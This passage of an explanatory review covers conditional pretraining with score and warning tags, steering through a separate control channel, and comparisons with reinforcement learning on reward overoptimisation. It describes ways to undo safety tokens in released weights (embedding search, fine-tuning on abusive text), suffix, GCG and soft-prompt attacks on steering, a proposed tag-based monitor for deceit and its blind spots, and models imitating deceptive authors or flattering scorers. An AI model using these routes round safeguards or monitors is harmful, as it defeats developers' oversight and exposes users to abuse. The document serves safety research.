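The reader also suggested deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the parameters just before release. If users can reach the model only through a company's servers, deletion adds little, because the company can reject any input that contains the token. (This is harder with labels written as ordinary words, which a company can't ban.)

Deletion matters more when a company publishes the parameters, but then an attacker can undo it. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, the token's embedding is a list of 768 numbers. Someone with a collection of abusive sentences x₁, …, xₘ can search for a new list v that maximises

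Σ log p(xᵢ | v)

and leave the rest of the model alone. The search would probably be cheap, because the rest of the network still contains everything that turned the old token into abuse. The reader acknowledged that someone could rediscover the embedding.

The team suggested going further and blocking the token's whole direction in activation space. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. To block a direction v, a developer replaces each activation h with

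h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) · v

which removes the part of h that points along v. When another reader asked how to do this in practice, the team said that just subtracting the token's embedding might sometimes work.

Blocking would probably disable the original token, but later layers may use other directions to represent that low-scoring text is coming. A developer could look for those directions by comparing activations after the two tokens. Even then, a prompt full of insults might lead the model to write more of them without any token. A more aggressive block could also impair the model's ability to recognise abuse, or damage the good token if the two embeddings overlap. Anyone with the parameters could still fine-tune the model on abusive text. Nobody in the exchange reported testing either proposal.

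The reader's last idea was to replace half of the text after the bad token with random noise to make the bad mode useless. Another reader guessed that this would hurt the good mode too, because the model needs the low-scoring text to learn from. The noise would also be easy to get around. After the bad token alone, the model would produce noise about half the time, but adding a few ordinary words after the token would be enough to make it continue with ordinary text.

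A more thorough remedy is to train a second model on what the first one writes in its good mode, and release only the second. Dearnaley suggests something like this in the comments on *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a 2023 forum post about the Korbak paper. (P(DOOM) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In the example, the first model has a tag for criminality, and Dearnaley expects the second to be bad at crime fiction. The second model would have no bad token to restore, but it would be much like a model trained on filtered text, and the developer would have to pay for two training runs.

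Filtering from the start makes more sense if the worry is dangerous knowledge rather than abusive style. Castillo and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses out of pretraining data to make models harder to fine-tune for harm.

### A warning tag as a detector

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used the model's knowledge of bad text. They trained a small safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and combined its scores with those of a larger language model to find unsafe passages. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in those passages only, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, so a passage of 200 tokens got about ten tags. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

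The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. If each position in a flagged passage has a 5% chance of a tag, a perfectly trained model predicts

p(tag next | text so far) = 0.05 · p(flagged | text so far)

The probability of the tag therefore tells the developer how likely it is that the scorer would have flagged the text. To use this, Maini and colleagues changed beam search, a method of generating text that keeps several partial continuations, called beams, and extends the most probable ones. Their version repeats four steps:

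1. Extend each beam with several likely next tokens.
2. Run the model on every extended beam and read off the probability that the warning tag comes next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining texts as the new beams.

A developer who uses a good token to get a certain kind of text relies on the token to outweigh the prompt. The warning tag can instead be used to judge how harmful text looks after the model has generated it. This avoids much of the trouble with unfamiliar pairings of score and prompt, because the training data contained many insults with warning tags in them, so the model has learned what to predict when an insult appears.

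However, the search can only choose among the candidates it has. Step 3 discards half of them, even when all are harmless, and keeps the rest, even when all are harmful. The search also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because the model has to process every candidate before the search can discard any.

Comparing candidates has one advantage over using a fixed probability threshold. In training, flagged passages were full of tags, so a long stretch without any is evidence that a passage is safe. The search always keeps tags out of its text. Suppose the words alone make it even odds that the scorer would flag a passage. After 100 tokens without a tag, a perfect model would put the chance of a flag at about 1 in 170, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. A fixed threshold would gradually stop working on doubtful passages like this one. The ranking isn't affected, because all the candidates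 have gone equally long without a tag.

The warning tag may also strongly trigger harmful output, because it appeared only in harmful text during training. Someone with the model's parameters could test this by putting the tag in the prompt. The paper's safety tests don't cover this.

### How much the tag contributes

The tag was only one of several changes Maini and colleagues made. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with, after instruction tuning and further fine-tuning on GSM8K's maths problems.

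| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with the warning tag and the search | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest pages complied more often than the one trained on everything. So filtering doesn't reliably remove the unwanted behaviour, which weakens the objection to tagging. But these tests measure whether a model complies, not whether its answer would help a criminal. A model that has never read about a crime may agree to help and then give useless advice.

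The paper's step-by-step comparison doesn't include a model trained with the tag but without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so it doesn't show what the tag would do by itself. The tagged model also seems to have trained on the original harmful pages, whereas the 20.0% model's training data included only rewritten versions of them.

Another of the paper's comparisons comes closer to isolating the tag's effect. When the team introduced the tag only in instruction tuning, a model with standard pretraining had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with 38.8% without the tag. This suggests that adding the tag late lowers the rate by roughly nine points.

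Maini and colleagues compare this 30% with the 8% from their full method and conclude that the tag has to be present from pretraining. The comparison doesn't support so firm a claim, because the 8% model was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had already brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tag. Tagging early is probably better, but a fair test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, with tags for only one of them.

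The changes to the data did not measurably reduce the model's ability. The model trained on raw text averaged 42.8% on nine standard benchmarks, and the one trained with refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%. The paper gives no such average for the tagged model.

### A warning light for deceit

Dearnaley proposes using the probability of a tag to watch for lying. A developer would build a classifier for deceit, run it over the training text and put tags around every passage in which a writer or speaker deceives someone. During generation, the developer would record the probability of the opening tag, then set it to zero. If the recorded probability rises in the middle of a conversation, the model is assigning a higher probability to deceptive text coming next, perhaps because of something in the user's prompt.

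Labelling deceit in training text is easier than catching a clever AI in a lie, because the classifier only has to recognise deceit by people who wrote their text years ago and had no reason to outwit it. Dearnaley thinks that a model like GPT-4 could do the labelling and that developers could then train a cheaper model to copy it.

One commenter objected that a model unable to write bad text couldn't warn anyone about bad things. Dearnaley replied that the tag should cover lies but not statements about lies, so that a model could still say that someone else was lying. The classifier would have to make this distinction consistently across the corpus.

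A harder problem is that many lies look the same as honest statements. "The rye bread sells out by nine" is a lie if the baker knows there will be plenty left at noon, but the sentence itself doesn't show that. A classifier can find only the deceit that the text reveals, such as a familiar type of scam email or a character whom the story later exposes. A model trained on these tags would learn what deceit looks like to a reader, so a warning signal based on what it learned could miss a plain, well-written lie.

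Dearnaley doesn't expect the method to withstand skilled attackers, or to work on systems much smarter than people, which could invent new kinds of bad behaviour. Other commenters worried that a software bug or leaked parameters could lead to a tag for bad behaviour being used to trigger it. The proposal remains untested, and Dearnaley suggests trying it in fine-tuning first because pretraining experiments are slow and expensive.

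### Starting the tag early or late

The tag can work as a detector only if the model gets enough practice at predicting it. The timing study by Sam and colleagues offers evidence on how early that practice should start. It compared four models, which got the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60% or never. The team tested the models straight after pretraining, after two further stages of training, and under attack. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

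| Test | Ordinary sampling | Beam search with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The last row is an exception to the rule that the beam search works best with an early start. That test used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a particular model more likely to comply. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these strings much better than the one that started immediately. Sam and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. A developer who expects determined attackers may therefore want a different schedule from one who expects ordinary misuse.

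The team also tested how well a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe pages using the model's internal activations. The classifier did best when the model had seen tags from the start of training, which fits the idea that early tags make a better detector. However, GPT-4o-mini labeled the pages for this test, and the tagging system had also learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's grades, so the test may overstate how well the model understands harm in general.

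An early start made the beam search slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This may be partly because generation stops if the model produces the warning tag, and a developer can then show the user a standard refusal. When the model did answer, an early start made its replies more helpful. The four models averaged between 35.6% and 37.2% on general ability, and the one that started at once did best.

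### A control channel outside the text

Score tokens and prompts normally enter a model through the same input, so a user's words can conflict with the token. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo and colleagues gave the labels a separate input and trained two models this way, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M.

The team cut the training text into segments of about 256 tokens and ran Google's Gemma 3 over each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, to find which of 65,536 features were active in each segment. They then discarded features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret and merged near-duplicates, which left the 844 features used for the larger model.

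The network's encoder reads the list of features for the next segment. The decoder writes the text and can use the encoder's output but can't change it. Because the labels change from segment to segment, a developer can steer the model differently as a text goes on. When no one supplies features, the model predicts them from the text so far, and a developer steers it by blending in the features for a concept.

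To test how well this control holds, Castillo and colleagues steered each model towards 50 concepts and attacked it with suffixes meant to make the concept disappear from the reply. A language model judged how strongly the concept came through, from 0 to 2. There were three kinds of attack:

- Another language model proposed up to eight suffixes for each concept and kept those that worked best.
- A second attacker model learned to write suffixes by reinforcement learning.
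- A soft prompt added four embeddings that the attacker could adjust freely by gradient descent, or restrict to mixtures of real words.

For its main comparisons, the team fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same steered conversations. One version's prompts gave the steering as an instruction, and the other's gave it as a list of features.

| Model and method | Score kept, proposed suffixes | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Score kept, soft prompts |
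|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features computed from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, features chosen from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, features in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Qwen2.5-3B, a much more capable model, kept only 26% of its score against the proposed suffixes when the team steered it with a plain prompt. It differs from Mancelle-400M in many ways besides the control channel, so the fairest comparison is between Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same data. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored 0.83 at best. The separate channel seems to make control harder to override from the prompt.

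The protection doesn't hold against attackers who can change the model's internals. When the team let the soft prompt write directly into extra vectors that feed 14 of the layers, the prompt removed most of the steering. Adding vectors to the model's activations weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as the other methods' steering. The team also says an attacker might use the prompt to distort the features the model predicts for itself, but expects this to require access to the parameters.

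Mancelle-3B was slightly less capable than the fine-tuned Pythia, scoring 35.0% on MMLU against 38.6%. The team attributes the gap to training the model for nearly ten passes over the same 54 billion tokens. Reusing the text also kept labelling to 5–10% of the compute budget. With a single pass over fresh text, labelling would take around half as much compute as training.

All of these attacks tried to remove a concept that the developer had asked for. Safety teams usually have the opposite problem, where a user demands something the developer wants to keep out of the reply. The features can also steer a model away from a concept, but the attacks didn't test whether this still works when a user demands the concept. The separate channel also strengthens the original objection, because if someone gains control of it and sets it to produce abuse, a prompt that asks for civility may have as little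 effect as the hostile suffixes did.

### Do tags survive later training?

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, and this can weaken what it learned before. Maini and colleagues compared models that had all been through safety training and looked similarly safe, then fine-tuned them on maths problems unrelated to harm. This nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining. The tagged model's rate rose only slightly, so the tag evidently still worked afterwards.

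The team reinforced the tag's meaning by including tagged examples in instruction tuning. Castillo and colleagues did much the same, fine-tuning on 396 million tokens of ordinary conversations and exercises and 140 million tokens of conversations that used the control channel. Neither result shows how long a tag's effect lasts if later training leaves the tag out. MeCo provides some evidence, because its web addresses still affected the model after a final tenth of pretraining on text without them, but that text was otherwise ordinary web text like the rest.

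None of these experiments tested whether a tag still works after the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. That training could weaken the link between the tag and harmful text, or it could leave the link intact but make the model's own writing unlike the text the tag was trained on. A developer could check the link by measuring the probability the model gives the tag on the same harmful and harmless pages before and after each stage of training. The same check would show whether the model can still write harmful text, since it probably can if it still tags such text correctly.

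## Is conditioning on a flawed score safer than optimising it?

Companies mostly rely on reinforcement learning to make their models behave well, and reinforcement learning uses the same kinds of error-prone scorer as conditional training. In their summary for AI safety researchers, Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to cause serious trouble in a capable model. They present their reasons as hypotheses because experiments on small models can't settle the question.

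### The case for conditioning

Part of their claim is that score tokens give better outer alignment than plain imitation. As an example, they say that a model trained only to imitate tends to agree with a user who states an opinion before asking a question, because agreement is consistent with the text so far.

The other reasons compare conditional training with reinforcement learning:

- Conditional training never pushes the model towards the highest possible score. It resembles quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top few percent of options instead of picking the very best.
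- The finished model still predicts human text, so developers can reason about it as a predictor. Human preferences on the web are diverse and inconsistent, but they rarely favour catastrophe.
- The training text is fixed in advance, so the model can't influence it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own output.
- The objective covers only the next token. That may be simple enough to make long-term goals less likely, including a plan to behave well only until training ends.

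### One target for both methods

The contrast is less sharp in theory. Let p be the original model, q the model in training and r(x) the reward for a text x. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so reinforcement learning maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over texts that q writes and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible q is

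q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof. Solving this formula for r(x) and putting the result into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q equals q\*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also interprets this optimum as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model would write only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

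Conditioning on the good token multiplies p(x) by p(good | x) and divides by p(good). If the reward is β · log p(good | x), the two methods have exactly the same target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends rewards of roughly this form, based on the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the text has some property. Such rewards make it easier to know what the trained model is conditioning on.

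With other rewards, the targets can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical reward model gives ordinary answers 0, good answers 3 and one kind of nonsense 20. The good token marks every answer that scores above 2.

| Answer | Reward | Original model | Good token | Reinforcement learning, β = 2 | Reinforcement learning, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 95% | 0% | 79% | 0.2% |
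| Good | 3 | 5% | Nearly 100% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Nonsense | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1.8% | 99.6% |

With β = 1, reinforcement learning turns a one-in-a-million answer into almost the whole output. The stronger penalty holds the nonsense down but leaves most answers ordinary. The good token makes the nonsense 20 times as common and no more, because it treats rewards of 3 and 20 alike. No text can become more common than this:

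p(x | good) ≤ p(x) / p(good)

This cap is the best mathematical support for the safety claim. Reinforcement learning can get a similar limit from a bounded reward, which Hubinger and colleagues also suggest. If the developer cut off all rewards at 3 and kept β = 1, only about one answer in 100,000 would be nonsense, but nearly half would be ordinary.

The cap also rises when the token is used repeatedly. If a developer puts a good token that marks 5% of text before each of ten sentences, the ten factors of 20 can multiply to about ten trillion for the whole passage. Korbak's toxicity model had only one token, at the start of each sample.

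### Searching for high scores

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model generates text, the scorer grades it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely in the next batch. If the scorer gives undeserved high scores to some odd phrase, the model can generate that phrase by chance and training can make it more frequent, even if no person ever wrote it. Conditional training grades only text that already exists, so a phrase that appears nowhere in the corpus never gets a high score.

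Hubinger and colleagues describe one advantage of reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to things people wrote, but does much less to stop it from writing things no person would. Reinforcement learning from human approval, by contrast, penalises output that people would reject, but not a failure to cover everything they might say. Models trained this way often settle on a narrow range of answers. Hubinger and colleagues think this might even be good for safety, because a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes write something bizarre.

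### Measured over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a flawed score before true quality drops. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the MeCo study.) Human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to copy its choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model against the copies.

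The score from the large reward model, which counted as the true one, rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the method, the size of the small reward model and the amount of its training data. The curves that fitted best were

reinforcement learning: true score = d · (a − b · log d)

best-of-n: true score = d · (a − b · d)

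In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. By this formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. At a given distance, a KL penalty raised the score from the small reward model but not the true score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

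The best-of-n result weakens the safety claim. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and returns only answers that the model could already have written, yet true quality still falls when n gets too large. Picking the best of 1,000 answers is close to conditioning on the top 0.1%, so using a good token that marked only the top 0.1% of text might also reduce true quality. Korbak's toxicity experiment used a much milder cutoff of 5%. With a cutoff, the KL divergence from the corpus is log(1/p(good)), which is 3.0 at 5% and 6.9 at 0.1%. Some of the safety of conditional training may therefore come from mild selection, and developers can also limit optimisation in reinforcement learning by stopping early.

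Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Normally distributed noise couldn't cause such a fall by itself, as the results on extreme scores showed. Conditional training has an advantage here if the scorer's training data covers human text well, though Detoxify was trained mainly on online comments.

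Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. These methods usually learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so having all the data in advance doesn't reliably prevent it either. GPT-4 judged the answers in those tests.

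The newest measurements add the amount of preference data to the law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence and s the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, they prove that

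gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2sM)))

Moving further from the original model can raise the limit only until K reaches the logarithm. After that, only more comparisons can raise it, and they do so slowly. If s is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the logarithmic limit by about 40%.

Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. Theirs had 70 billion parameters, and they tested the law by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices and recording the best true reward each could achieve. The square root of log M fitted the results closely, both for best-of-n and for a direct approximation of q\*. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

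The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, including conditioning, so we can also use it to roughly compare the efficiency of different methods. If quality is normally distributed and the scorer is perfect, conditioning on the top 5% raises average quality by 2.06 standard deviations. The reinforcement-learning optimum with the same KL divergence raises it by 2.45, so conditioning's cap comes with a smaller gain in quality.

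### Why Russo calls conditioning conservative

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo treats conditioning as a way of improving a policy and asks what it optimises. He proves that it gives the largest first-order improvement in the success rate within a fixed distance of the old policy. The distance is not KL but the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for an old policy p and a new policy q is

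χ²(q ‖ p) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x) − 1)²

This measure makes it very costly to rely on actions that used to be rare. Suppose an action had a probability of one in a million. For a fixed χ² distance, its new probability can reach roughly one in a thousand. For a fixed KL distance, it can reach about 7%. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

When a policy is conditioned on success, the developer doesn't choose how far it moves. Russo shows that, at every step, the relative improvement equals the χ² distance moved, and both equal the variance in success rates across the old policy's actions divided by the square of their average. If two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy plays them equally, conditioning on a win raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always playing the better machine would give 50.5%, so conditioning has closed 1% of the gap. Exact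 conditioning on success can never lower the success rate, and when it fails to help, the developer can see that the policy has hardly moved.

This guarantee covers success as the scorer defines it. If people care about something else, the improvement depends on the correlation between an action's chance of passing and its real value. If that correlation is negative, conditioning makes things worse, as it did at very high thresholds in his simulation of slot machines.

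The guarantee of caution also applies only to a single round. A developer can condition a policy on success, collect new data from the result and condition again. Russo shows that if the developer collects new data after every small training step, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, apart from a difference in step size. Quark already resembles this somewhat, because it samples and scores repeatedly. Pretraining on human text with score tokens is a single round, but if a company fills its next corpus with high-scoring output from its last model, it adds another. After five rounds of keeping the top 5%, the cap grows from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3.2 million.

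### Luck

Return conditioning doesn't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones, since both can lead to a high return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. With illustrative numbers, one action always gives a return of 0.99, and the other gives 1 in 1% of tries and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever gives a return of 1 in the training data, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets an average return of 0.01 instead of 0.99.

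Conditioning on 0.99 would solve this case, but no target solves every case. In another of the paper's examples, the good action makes up 1% of the data and succeeds 99% of the time, while the bad action makes up 99% of the data and succeeds 1% of the time. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks the bad action half the time.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In data from a player who chose at random, a third of the returns of 1 came from the second action. Even with unlimited data, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 would therefore choose that action a third of the time and average −0.17.

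Text generation avoids the basic problem because nothing random happens between choosing a token and adding it to the text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that in a fully deterministic setting, a perfectly trained policy achieves the return it is conditioned on if that return occurs in the data.

Luck matters again when the score depends on something outside the text. A joke may get many votes because of who happened to be online. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with randomness, because a speaker can't control the other person's reply. If a salesperson's messages get the good token whenever the customer buys, some poor messages will get it too.

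Facts that the model can't know have the same effect. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know", and that guesses on some obscure subject are right a quarter of the time. All the texts that scored 1 contain confident guesses. A model asked for a score of 1 will therefore guess too, and will average 0.25 on new questions of this kind, when "I don't know" would have scored 0.5.

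To remedy this, Paster and colleagues group recordings by the player's actions, ignoring chance events, and label each recording with its group's average return. In their gambling game, this raised the average return from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. In the quiz example, guesses would get the label 0.25 and admissions of ignorance 0.5, so asking for the highest label would produce an honest answer. Deciding which answers belong in the same group is the hard part with real text.

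### Text written to please the scorer

A high score may mark text whose author was good at getting high scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The model could learn to aim for beauty, for the rater's particular tastes, or for what a flatterer would produce to win the rater's approval, and all three would earn the same reward. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. A score token is ambiguous in the same way.

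Conditional training is partly protected against text that fools the scorer, because most web authors wrote without any knowledge of the scorer and few can have been trying to fool it. Reinforcement learning can produce such text even if the corpus contains none. But many web authors write to please search engines or impatient readers, and a scorer that favours the same features will give their text high scores. The protection will also weaken if website owners learn which scorers AI companies use and start writing for them. The cap on how much conditioning can amplify a fault helps little when the fault is common. If flattery makes up 1% of the corpus and all of it passes a cutoff that admits 5% of the corpus, it makes up 20% of the text after the good token.

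### Imitating harmful authors

A model that predicts human text can also predict what dangerous people would write, and a very capable one might predict what dangerous AI systems would write. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for text that no human could plausibly have written. If a developer asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, written today, a strong predictor might treat a deceptive superintelligence as a more likely author than any living researcher, and write what such a system would write.

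A score token makes it easy to ask for a score far above any in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem in Decision Transformer, where the user specifies the reward. They like being able to ask for exactly the level of ability the model has, and no more. But they consider the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning for careless users, who might ask for rewards that high.

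"Conditioning Predictive Models" mainly recommends making the model predict humans. Developers could do this with metadata conditioning, by prompting for text labelled as coming from a trusted source. They would need to keep the labels in the training data accurate, or the model might learn that labels are sometimes false. Korbak and colleagues likewise expect predictable behaviour only while prompts stay close to the pretraining text. That restriction is a serious drawback, since developers will want answers better than any in the corpus.

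This objection doesn't clearly favour reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure, but think a model fine-tuned with human feedback may also be a predictor, conditioned on something less clear than a score token. If so, it could also imitate a harmful author, and its developers would find it harder to tell which one. The whole argument is about models that predict the world far better than the small ones in Korbak's experiments, so those experiments offer no evidence about it.

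### Preferences that conflict

A single score also hides disagreement between people. In their 2022 paper, Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and they doubt that there is one true set of preferences for a reward model to learn. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, a scorer trained on their votes will give blunt answers higher scores for everyone. Reinforcement learning with a single reward has the same problem.

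Score tokens let developers keep the preferences separate. Korbak and colleagues suggest labelling text with how well it satisfies each of many distinct preferences, and Castillo and colleagues' work with 844 features shows that a model can handle many labels. A developer could then ask for blunt but polite answers, or let each user choose.

However, each added request makes the selection stricter. If ten preferences are independent and half of all text satisfies each one, only one text in 1,024 satisfies all ten. The cap then rises to 1,024, and the model has few examples to learn from. When preferences conflict, there may be no examples. For example, a user who asks for a reference letter that is both completely frank and certain to please the candidate may be asking for a combination of tokens that never occurred in training.
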